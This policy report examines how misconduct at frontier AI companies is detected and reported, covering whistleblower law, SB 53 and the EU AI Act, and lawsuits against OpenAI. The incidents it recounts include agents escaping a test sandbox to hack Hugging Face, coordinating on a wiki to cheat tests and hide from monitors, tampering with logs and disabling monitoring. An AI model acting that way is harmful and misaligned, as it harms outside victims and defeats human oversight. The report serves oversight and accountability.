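| Incident | OpenAI agents used a German wiki as a message board from May 2026 | The wiki's moderators | Over three months for the public; unclear for the European Commission | Unnamed sources told Reuters what OpenAI had known |
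| Incident | An OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026 | OpenAI, in a later review | 83 days | None known |
| Incident | Claude models broke into outside systems during tests, in four cases | Unclear | Unclear; Anthropic disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September 2026 | None known |
| Incident | A separate case involving Claude | UK government testers | Unclear | The testers reported it |

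### Cases missing from the table

No case in the table begins with an employee's report to an authority. Staff may rarely make such reports, or the reports may stay confidential. The wiki case shows that confidentiality is a realistic explanation. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it an incident report, but only after journalists had revealed the incident, and it would not say when the report had arrived (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). If an engineer had reported a breach to California's attorney general in March, the public might still not know.

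The table can't give a detection rate either, because nobody can count the breaches that remain hidden. It also omits some known breaches. It includes three incidents at OpenAI, but Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", as quoted in CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

The cases are also unrepresentative. An agent that breaks into another company's servers leaves traces for the victim to find, and anybody can compare a published safety report with a published framework. The team in the earlier example, which ran only half of its biological-weapons tests, leaves no such evidence. We would therefore expect the table to contain no cases of that kind even if they were common. The table probably also understates how long breaches take to surface, since a breach from 2026 that takes three years to surface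 can't be included until 2029.

A regulator could estimate the number of undiscovered incidents by comparing two independent searches, as ecologists do to estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose a company's own review finds 60 incidents and outside researchers find 12, eight of which the company also found. The company has found two-thirds of the outsiders' incidents. If it has also found two-thirds of all incidents, the total is 90. The two searches together found 64, so about 26 would still be unknown. The true number is probably higher, because both searches will tend to find the same conspicuous incidents. The method also requires the company to hand over its full list.

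### The Hugging Face hack, day by day

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. It gave them a set of cybersecurity tasks called ExploitGym in a test environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents could reach Artifactory, an internal service that supplied them with software packages, and they turned it into a way out. These are the main dates in the incident report that OpenAI published in August:

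- **12 May:** During an earlier training run, an agent left a note in Artifactory asking for a missing file. Other agents found such notes the next day and began using the service as a message board.
- **26 May:** Agents used a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access.
- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and on-call staff advised that nobody needed to stop it.
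- **5 July:** After Artifactory crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They rebuilt the service, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents got back onto the internet.
- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face, ran code on 41 of its production servers and copied four private code repositories.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face announced that an unknown attacker had broken in.
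- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to start shutting down the tests.
- **20 July:** OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
- **21 July:** OpenAI acknowledged this publicly.

Hugging Face found the intrusion because it had good monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how AI tools picked out the attack from the company's security data and helped analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The company reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't know whose model had powered it.

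The two companies had to compare records to identify the attacker. OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face on 17 July as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had taken any of OpenAI's data. The alert two days later concerned a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems. While investigating it, OpenAI's staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. If the agents had not attacked OpenAI's systems, the companies might have taken much longer to find the link.

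OpenAI (2026) said in its first public statement that its security team had discovered the unusual activity. This was true of the 19 July alert but was too flattering as an account of the whole episode. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI hadn't noticed the hack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it, according to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. OpenAI's report later confirmed the delay.

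The warnings failed because OpenAI staff noticed the forbidden activity but did not recognise how serious it was. Fear of retaliation doesn't seem to explain the failure. Staff first saw the activity 56 days before the public announcement, and responders knew about the message board two weeks before the agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of incident response did not know in early July that the message board existed or that the agents' communication mattered.

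Whistleblower protection would have done little to prompt a report from someone who thought they were looking at a nuisance. A list of events that staff must always escalate could have helped. OpenAI is now writing one, which will cover attempts to get around boundaries and unauthorised coordination between agents. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the hack. That is plausible, but it is much easier to say what an alarm would have caught once everyone knows what to look for.

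### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's tests

The hack led OpenAI to review billions of agent runs for other misbehaviour. The review found the Medicare intrusion, so one victim's disclosure helped another learn what had happened.

Early on 19 June, Australian time, an AI agent researching medical spending broke into a website that publishes Medicare statistics. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from almost 100 pages of emails and texts that the government released at a senator's request. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed the public tip-off inbox of Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare. Staff noticed the email about 36 hours later, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after OpenAI sent it.

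The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had used an unacceptable method. The company attributed the gap between August and September to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and the deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", as quoted in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. A taskforce is examining whether anyone committed a crime.

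A legal reporting deadline would have shortened this delay less than the complaints imply. If OpenAI discovered the intrusion on 12 August, 54 of the 83 days had passed before anyone knew about it. A 15-day deadline from then would have brought the notice forward by two weeks, to 27 August. Services Australia had not spotted the intrusion itself, whereas Hugging Face caught its intruders within days, so whether victims detect an intrusion depends heavily on how well they monitor their systems.

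Anthropic made the first of its own disclosures on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's admission. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the Hugging Face hack prompted other companies to check their records or speak up. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) examines four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

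Anthropic judged that the models had behaved recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment. These conclusions are Anthropic's own, but the company had little to gain from calling its models misaligned when it could have blamed the configuration error alone.

The case from UK government testers is the only one in the table that an outside assessor reported first. METR and Redwood Research also did a valuable investigation at OpenAI, but it began after the public knew about the hack. The two groups counted 1,200 agents on the message board, about 700 of which joined the attack, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

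### The German wiki

In late August, two researchers searching the internet for unauthorised AI activity found more than 15,000 edits by AI agents on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers that anyone can edit. The researchers were Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety non-profit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a former trader. The agents had been swapping tips on how to cheat in tests, get around OpenAI's restrictions and disguise their behaviour. About half used names that pointed to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to NDTV's *Rouge OpenAI Agents Planned Heist, Hacked Website, Went Undetected*, a Reuters story from 4 September.

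The site's moderators had begun deleting the pages in June, and one agent responded by posting a workaround for the others. Nolan writes that the activity later stopped abruptly after people or systems linked to OpenAI visited the site. The researchers inferred that employees had found out and shut the agents down.

Insiders could say what the company had known. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had learned of the incident weeks earlier and kept it quiet. Four people said that attempts to widen the internal investigation had met resistance, including from legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. It also said that the wiki activity had nothing to do with Hugging Face and so did not belong in its report on that hack.

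On 5 September, the day after the story appeared, OpenAI acknowledged the incident. It said that the industry had no clear standard for reporting this kind of misbehaviour and that its own disclosures needed to expand, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI acknowledges agents' misuse of German wiki* (2026). The lack of a standard explains some of the silence, but it is a weaker excuse for refusing to answer a direct question, which Representative Pat Ryan says OpenAI did when he and a colleague asked about similar cases after the Hugging Face hack.

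The EU requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, thinks existing US transparency laws don't cover these events at all. He may be slightly too pessimistic, because SB 53 requires developers to report some cases in which a model deceives them. The wiki agents shared ways to hide from human monitors, and METR and Redwood found that the Hugging Face agents tampered with logs of their own actions. OpenAI could still argue that neither case had to be reported, because the law covers such deception only if it materially raises catastrophic risk.

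### Complaints based on public documents

The Midas Project has accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 on two occasions. It compares OpenAI's promises with what the company later publishes, and it has no access to the company's internal records.

The first complaint came in February, about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had classed the model as a "high" cybersecurity risk under its Preparedness Framework, which calls for safeguards against deceptive or otherwise misaligned behaviour at that level. The Midas Project said these safeguards appeared to be missing. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI replied that the framework was ambiguously worded and required the safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. The company said tests and expert judgement suggested that this model could not.

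OpenAI published that interpretation in the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the release. The Midas Project replied that OpenAI should have clarified the rule beforehand and couldn't prove the model lacked autonomy. OpenAI had admitted that it had no definitive test for autonomy. OpenAI may always have meant the rule this way, but staff who wanted to report a breach in January could not have known that. The California attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating.

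In July, Johnston and other experts asked whether the models behind the Hugging Face hack had reached "critical", the framework's highest level, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has*, describes two ways for a model to qualify:

- It can independently find and exploit unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems.
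- It can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal.

Johnston thought a plain reading put the models over the "critical" threshold, but he conceded that the flaws they exploited might not have been severe enough for the first test. The second test depends on whether Hugging Face was well defended and whether "solve this test" counts as a general goal, and it doesn't mention severity. OpenAI didn't answer the question directly but said it was carrying out a thorough review. By 25 July it had stopped training and using the research model that led the attack, so it may have done what the framework required without saying the model had reached "critical".

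The September complaint is simpler. In May, OpenAI had published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document to meet legal requirements, which sets out risk tiers for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company promised to give each new model a tier in each category. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing any tiers. The Midas Project counts at least three violations, which could cost OpenAI up to $1 million each, or $3 million in total.

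OpenAI says it is confident that it complies with SB 53. It assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and says the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. But the Midas Project points out that the Preparedness Framework includes no assessment for loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made most urgent.

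This is the best-supported of the allegations against OpenAI, because anyone can check that the tiers are missing from the published documents. But outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI assigned tiers privately. If it did, the dispute is only about whether it had to publish them; otherwise, it skipped a promised assessment three times. An employee with access to the records could say whether the tiers were assigned, and could report a violation under section 1102.5.

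A similar comparison revealed an apparent breach by xAI in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. The company published a framework that barred the release of any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%, according to modelrepublic, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. xAI said the limit didn't apply because the model was designed for coding. modelrepublic replies that loss of control is arguably a greater danger in a model that acts on its own. Because the framework was voluntary at the time, no authority could have penalised xAI even for an undisputed breach.

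### The OpenAI insiders of 2024

Employees who have spoken publicly have mostly raised general concerns about their company's direction. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on controlling future AI systems at OpenAI, lost his job in April 2024, reportedly for leaking information (Transformer, *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*). He says this was a pretext and that the company fired him for taking security concerns to the board, according to the newsletter thezvi. He says the supposed leak was a safety planning document he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. He had warned about weak security but is not known to have reported a breach of any law, and no public change at OpenAI clearly followed from his warning.

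Daniel Kokotajlo resigned the same month because he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as AI approached human ability. His concern was also general, but OpenAI then ended its non-disparagement policy because of something much more specific, an exit agreement whose terms journalists could read and ask the company to defend.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They asked for an end to agreements that forbid criticism, an anonymous way to reach boards, regulators and independent experts, and protection for staff who go public after other channels fail. They didn't accuse any company of a particular violation. SB 53 later required large developers to have an anonymous internal channel, but California law still doesn't expressly protect employees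 who go public.

The next month, OpenAI employees did report a possible rule violation in their complaint to the Securities and Exchange Commission about the company's confidentiality agreements. The possible violation concerned contracts rather than models, so nobody had to judge whether a system was dangerous.

### Dismissals and a resignation in 2026

OpenAI and the safety executive it dismissed in January 2026 disagree about the reason. She had objected to a product launch, but nothing public suggests that she reported a breach of the framework or the law, or that OpenAI changed its safety rules as a result.

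Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned after the Hugging Face hack and issued dire warnings about where AI was heading. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR story, mentions the resignation without naming Coxon and describes no breach by Anthropic. It reports that the departure caught lawmakers' attention, but the hack had already put Anthropic and its rivals under pressure, so the effect of one resignation is hard to isolate.

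General warnings have become fairly common among AI staff. In July, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter calling for a slower pace of development. One of them, Jasmine Wang of OpenAI, guessed that the signers made up 8% to 10% of all staff at frontier developers. Signing a letter with 1,000 colleagues carries much less risk than being the only person to report a skipped test, and it requires no confidential evidence.

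At the start of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak. Korbak had been the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face hack, and Balesni had worked on it too. Each describes a different explanation from the company:

- Korbak says that managers told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, gave no details and put nothing in writing. He says that talking to METR was his job.
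- Balesni says that they objected to how much he talked to outside safety groups and implied that he had leaked company secrets, which he denies.
- Wang says that the reason was access to an executive's email. She had needed the access for earlier work, she says, and couldn't get the IT department to remove it.

Korbak believes the real reason for his dismissal was his repeated warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. In an open letter, the three fired researchers said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. They also said Wang had told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

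OpenAI says an investigation found violations of clear policies on sensitive information and a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what the letter described. In a statement in The Indian Express (2026), it said it has never fired anyone for raising concerns and generally keeps employment matters private. It also told NPR that each of the three had broken its policies more than once. Privacy is a legitimate reason to withhold details, and it would also protect the researchers if they had done something embarrassing. But without details, outsiders can't check OpenAI's account, and its remaining staff can't tell which conduct to avoid.

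The researchers warned of a danger but did not report a violation of SB 53 or the framework. California's 90-day presumption of retaliation applies only after a protected report, and a court might not accept that losing a monitoring method is a "specific and substantial danger". The researchers would have had a clearer claim if they had reported that OpenAI had skipped a test it was legally required to run.

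OpenAI said it agreed with the letter's recommendations to keep its commitment to embedded evaluators, preserve its ability to monitor its models and support open discussion with outside researchers. It promised to announce within weeks contracts with outside assessors. The letter also asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. Without such rules, a tester who wants to show an evaluator the log with six missing test runs has to guess whether OpenAI would treat that as a leak.

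## What authorities can do with a report

A tester who fears that OpenAI would treat sharing a log as a leak could take the log to California instead. The law would protect an employee who did so, but it gives the state wide discretion over how to respond.

### Two offices in California

Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services mainly collects information. Developers send it reports of critical safety incidents and summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. They send the summaries every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The attorney general receives whistleblowers' reports and is the only official who can sue for the act's penalties.

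Suppose the tester at the invented company sends the Office of Emergency Services the log showing that six biological-weapons tests are missing. The office has to ask on its reporting form why the event qualifies as a critical safety incident. The skipped tests don't qualify, because no model has hurt or deceived anyone. The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) requires the office to review incident reports from developers but lets it choose whether to review those from the public. The act also expressly lets the office forward incident reports and covered employees' reports to other state agencies. If the tester is not a covered employee, the log might reach the attorney general only if an official notices that it shows a different kind of violation and decides to forward it.

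The tester would do better to report directly to the attorney general. SB 53 gives that office no new way to obtain records, but the office can already subpoena them under its general powers. If the records confirm the breach, the attorney general can sue for a fine, which is the only remedy in SB 53's penalty section. The attorney general has to rely on other laws to get a court order that stops staff from using the model until the tests are done.

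| | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Main reports received | Critical safety incidents and summaries of internal risk | Employees' reports of violations and catastrophic risks |
| Duty under SB 53 to review them | Only developers' incident reports | None |
| Power to demand records | None in SB 53 | Subpoenas, under general law |
| Power to stop dangerous conduct | No clear power | Can ask a court, under general law |
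| Power to fine under SB 53 | None | Can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation |

SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law, and its staff can report the lie, but SB 53 sets no fine for it.

The split can also leave related evidence with different authorities. Suppose the company's quarterly summary states that the team ran all 12 tests. SB 53's ban on false statements isn't limited to public ones, so this could be a second violation, and anyone who compared the summary with the log would see the discrepancy. But the Office of Emergency Services has the summary and the attorney general has the log. The office must restrict such summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and they are not among the documents that the act expressly lets it forward. The attorney general could demand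 the company's own copy, but someone would have to think to ask for it.

California may stop receiving some incident reports. The Office of Emergency Services can accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule as compliance with SB 53, even if the federal rule doesn't require companies to report incidents to the state.

### Dangers that break no law

Now suppose the team runs all 12 tests, the model passes, and a safety researcher still has good evidence that the model could help someone make a biological weapon. California law protects the researcher's report to the attorney general. But as the Institute for Law & AI points out, the attorney general has no clear mandate to step in when nobody has broken a law, and the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. The attorney general could forward the report to the governor, the legislature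 or the federal government, but they might not act even if they believed it.

Public nuisance law might fill this gap. California is using it against OpenAI, arguing that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value. If the courts accept that argument, the attorney general could act on a serious danger without proving that a company broke an AI law. But the researcher's case would be harder than the OpenAI case, because a judge would have to restrict a model that had not yet harmed anyone.

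Under the AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate the most capable AI models itself. If the results raise serious concern about a systemic risk, it can ask the developer to reduce the risk and can fine a developer that refuses.

### What the public can see

Under SB 53, California's public records law does not cover reports of critical safety incidents, companies' summaries of internal risk, or reports from covered employees. These exemptions are reasonable because a detailed account of how a model evaded monitoring could help attackers, and an employee's report might identify its author.

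In place of the documents, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an anonymised annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. This requirement starts in January 2027, as does the one for the attorney general's summary of covered employees' reports. Both offices send their summaries to the legislature and the governor. The act doesn't require the offices to publish the summaries, but it doesn't exempt the summaries from public records requests.

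These summaries may contain very little, because the offices must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. There are also so few frontier developers that even a short description of an incident could reveal which company was involved. A product engineer's report of skipped tests would appear in neither summary.

The attorney general could still make the summary useful to insiders by stating how many reports led to an investigation, which the act allows but doesn't require. Many of the AI employees who answered the survey described earlier doubted that the government would act, and this number would help them judge whether it does.

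### What a $1 million cap can deter

SB 53 sets each fine according to the severity of the violation, up to $1 million. If *p* is the chance that the state catches and fines the company, the expected fine for one violation is at most

p × $1,000,000

If the chance of a $1 million penalty is 30%, the expected penalty is $300,000. At the 9% in the first illustrative example, it is $90,000. Better whistleblowing, auditing or monitoring cannot raise it above $1 million, which a company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in every 17.5 hours.

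Suppose that skipping the six tests lets staff start using a model two weeks early, which is worth $2 million to the company. If the law treats the shortcut as one violation, a company that cares only about money would skip the tests even if it were certain to be caught.

The number of violations therefore matters as much as the chance of detection, but SB 53 doesn't define how to count them. If each missing test is a violation and a false statement about the tests is another, the maximum fine rises to $7 million. With a 30% chance of that fine, the expected cost is $2.1 million, just enough to make the shortcut unprofitable.

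The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for intentional or negligent breaches. The table compares the largest possible expected fines, using a company with €10 billion in turnover for the European column.

| Chance of being caught and fined | SB 53, one violation | SB 53, seven violations | EU AI Act |
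|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | $90,000 | $630,000 | €27 million |
| 30% | $300,000 | $2.1 million | €90 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $7 million | €300 million |

The Commission may never impose a fine close to the maximum. But even a 1% chance of a €300 million fine has a higher expected cost than a guaranteed $1 million fine in California.

Companies also care about their reputations. If a public finding that the invented company skipped its tests cost it 2% of its $500 million in revenue, it would lose $10 million. A 30% chance of that loss adds $3 million to the expected cost, ten times the $300,000 expected from the maximum fine for a single violation. The 2% is a guess, and the loss occurs only if customers find out. Since California keeps the reports confidential, customers might not hear of a breach unless the attorney general sues or the company or an insider goes public.

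A court order could cost even more, especially if it delayed a major release. California is now seeking such orders against OpenAI under laws much older than SB 53.

### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face hack in early September 2026. OpenAI had signed a binding agreement when Bonta cleared its restructuring in 2025, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises a Politico story. The agreement's security commitments included an internal committee to review the safety and security of each model. Bonta also said in September that he was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*.

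On 1 October, California Attorney General Bonta announced that he had served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, a legal demand for information (Grande, 2026, *Calif. AG Latest To Subpoena OpenAI Over Hacking Risks*). His office said it had served the subpoena the day before, as part of a broader inquiry into cybersecurity incidents involving the company and its models. The office asked anyone with information about these or similar incidents to come forward.

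Bonta sued on 16 November, 47 days after serving the subpoena. The defendants are the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, along with 100 unnamed parties whom the state may identify later. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims:

- **Unfair competition.** California's Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled people about the safety of its testing and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission.
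- **Public nuisance.** The state argues that OpenAI's unsafe development and testing threaten businesses, public institutions and internet users.

Much of the case is about what OpenAI should have foreseen. The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), because the company chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. The state also notes that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, according to CBS News. It alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. OpenAI's own account of the earlier alerts gives this allegation considerable support, although the company could more easily defend missing the signs than ignoring them.

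The complaint also covers events after the hack, citing OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

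### The dispute over the subpoenas

OpenAI told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. A state inquiry can therefore obtain information that the public didn't have, although the figure doesn't mean that there were 80 attacks on other organisations.

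According to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026), the complaint says that OpenAI otherwise answered the subpoenas with only "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen partly blacked-out messages to outsiders that described certain incidents in general terms. The state says that OpenAI has not answered detailed questions about the 80 incidents.

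*California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform* (Myrow, 2026) reports that OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it has briefed the office several times. OpenAI says it has found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack. It also points to the technical and independent reports it published, the organisations it notified and the safeguards it strengthened. These replies don't fully address the complaint, because a company can hold briefings and publish reports without answering the questions in a subpoena. Outsiders would need to see the questions and answers to know who is right.

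An insider could make a large difference at this stage. An investigator who doesn't know what records exist has to ask broad questions, which a company can answer with general documents. If an employee names the log, the date and the person who approved the tests, the state can make a demand that is much harder to evade.

### Why the case doesn't depend on SB 53

Press accounts of the complaint list only the two claims, neither under SB 53. The state requests a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, which also fits the Unfair Competition Law and not SB 53. The state could still use a breach of SB 53 to support its first claim, since the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" practices.

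Under the older laws, the state doesn't have to show that the hack met SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident or win an argument about what OpenAI's framework required. It can also ask a court to order OpenAI to change how it tests its models and to give up profits from the alleged misconduct.

The size of the fines would depend on how the court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents and fined both named defendants for each, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it instead counted one violation for each of 100,000 customers OpenAI had misled, the total would be $500 million.

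The case grew out of the incident that OpenAI acknowledged in July, after Hugging Face detected the intrusion, and it draws partly on OpenAI's later disclosures. No known whistleblower report prompted it. Employees may have given the state confidential information since the incident, but there is no public evidence that they did.

OpenAI objects that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The objection is serious if the state sues whichever company discloses the most, because other companies will then disclose less. OpenAI had limited room to stay silent about Hugging Face, where the victim already had evidence, but many of the 80 incidents might have stayed hidden if the company had not reported them. SB 53 makes this problem worse because its low cap limits the penalty for concealing a reportable incident to $1 million per violation,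 while disclosing one may lead to years of litigation. The state could reduce the incentive to hide incidents by promising lower penalties to companies that report promptly and answer questions fully.

No court has ruled on the allegations. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Myrow that the suit could lead to a court order for better monitoring and safeguards, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could show more fully what happened. A settlement might keep much of that evidence from the public.

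### Other states and the Federal Trade Commission

Before California demanded answers, the Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena on 24 August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). Fifteen states told OpenAI to preserve its records of the hack, and *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office) describes their demand for accountability. Florida went further and asked a court to stop OpenAI's frontier work unless a third party oversees it, according to *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* (Tom's Hardware).

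The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, is investigating the AI industry. In mid-October, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations. CBS News reported that the agency sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026) that the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

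The FTC is using its existing power over unfair and deceptive practices. It generally can't fine a company for a first violation of that kind, but it can seek an order, and then penalties if the company violates that order. Myrow notes that such investigations can take years.

The investigation still helps insiders. SB 53 protects covered employees who report to a "federal authority", and until recently it was hard to name one interested in AI safety. A researcher who knows that a company lied about its tests can now approach the FTC, which is already asking about safeguards. The case is weaker if the researcher knows only that a model is dangerous, because the FTC's interest depends on whether the company deceived or unfairly harmed consumers.

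### Sorting useful reports from the rest

Anyone can submit an incident report to the Office of Emergency Services, so someone has to separate serious warnings from mistakes, complaints about chatbots and made-up reports. California has published no figures on how many reports it receives or how many are false. Singer, Bateman and colleagues list how the state sorts incident information among the early implementation choices that will affect how it manages AI risks for years.

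Suppose the office receives 200 reports a month, of which four describe a real and serious problem, and an expert needs 40 hours to investigate each report. Investigating all 200 would take 8,000 hours a month, or 50 full-time experts.

Now suppose junior staff first spend half an hour on each report and forward 90% of the serious ones and 10% of the others. The experts then receive about 23 reports, which six people can handle, but the office misses a serious report about once every two and a half months. It would miss more if it screened more strictly to save more time.

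A vague report can waste more time than a specific one that is false. If a report falsely claims that a team skipped six named tests on 5 March, an investigator can disprove it fairly quickly with the test log. A report that "management doesn't take biological risk seriously" might be true, but an investigator wouldn't know which records to request. A good reporting form would ask for the model, the test, the date and the location of any evidence. SB 53 requires four items, which include the date and a short description but not the evidence.

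Good screening also depends on who reads the reports. The Office of Emergency Services receives them through a portal run by its cybersecurity centre, described in Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The centre's staff should be well placed to understand an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but may need help to judge whether six biological tests can replace 12. Michael Chen, who worked on the report by Singer and colleagues, now works at the office and brings some AI policy expertise. The attorney general's office had announced it was hiring an AI expert. The Institute for Law & AI argues that both offices need specialist knowledge and should work closely together. Working together would also help when one office has the log and the other has the company's summary.

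Even an expert will often need to ask the sender a question, such as which version of the model the team tested. An anonymous sender who leaves no contact details can't answer. Some companies' internal platforms let senders exchange messages with the company anonymously, but SB 53 doesn't require the state to offer this.

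## How reporting compares with mandatory monitoring

If a law required companies to keep test logs and let officials read them, an authority could check the logs even when it can't question the anonymous sender of a report. Nobody knows what share of breaches at AI companies such checks would find, or what share reports reveal now. Researchers have measured the equivalent shares in hospitals, and have come fairly close to doing so in corporate finance and ordinary workplaces.

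Most published figures are each method's share of the cases that came to light, which is easy to misread as its detection rate. Measuring a detection rate takes a separate, much more thorough search for the breaches that nobody noticed. If a company has 100 breaches, of which staff reports reveal six and inspections four, then reports account for 60% of known cases but have a detection rate of 6%.

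### Staff reports in hospitals

Hospitals allow the cleanest comparison because staff write down most of what happens to a patient. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) studied the records of 795 adults who had stayed in three American hospitals in October 2004, all of which had strong safety programmes.

One hospital study compared voluntary staff reports with two other methods of detecting harm to patients. One was an automated screen of the codes that hospitals assign when a patient leaves. The other was the Global Trigger Tool, in which nurses and pharmacists search a patient's chart for clues, such as an antidote or an abnormal laboratory result, and investigate any they find. A doctor then checks their conclusions.

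The trigger tool found 354 harms, the automated screen found 35, and staff reports found 4. Staff reported none of the eight harms in the most severe category, death.

At one hospital, a separate team read everything available about each patient to estimate how many had come to harm and what share of those patients each method detected. The team also tested a broader automated screen.

| Method | Harmed patients it identified | Unharmed patients it correctly cleared |
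|---|---|---|
| Trigger-based record review | 94.9% | 100% |
| Broad automated screen | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Narrow automated screen | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Staff reports | 0% | 100% |

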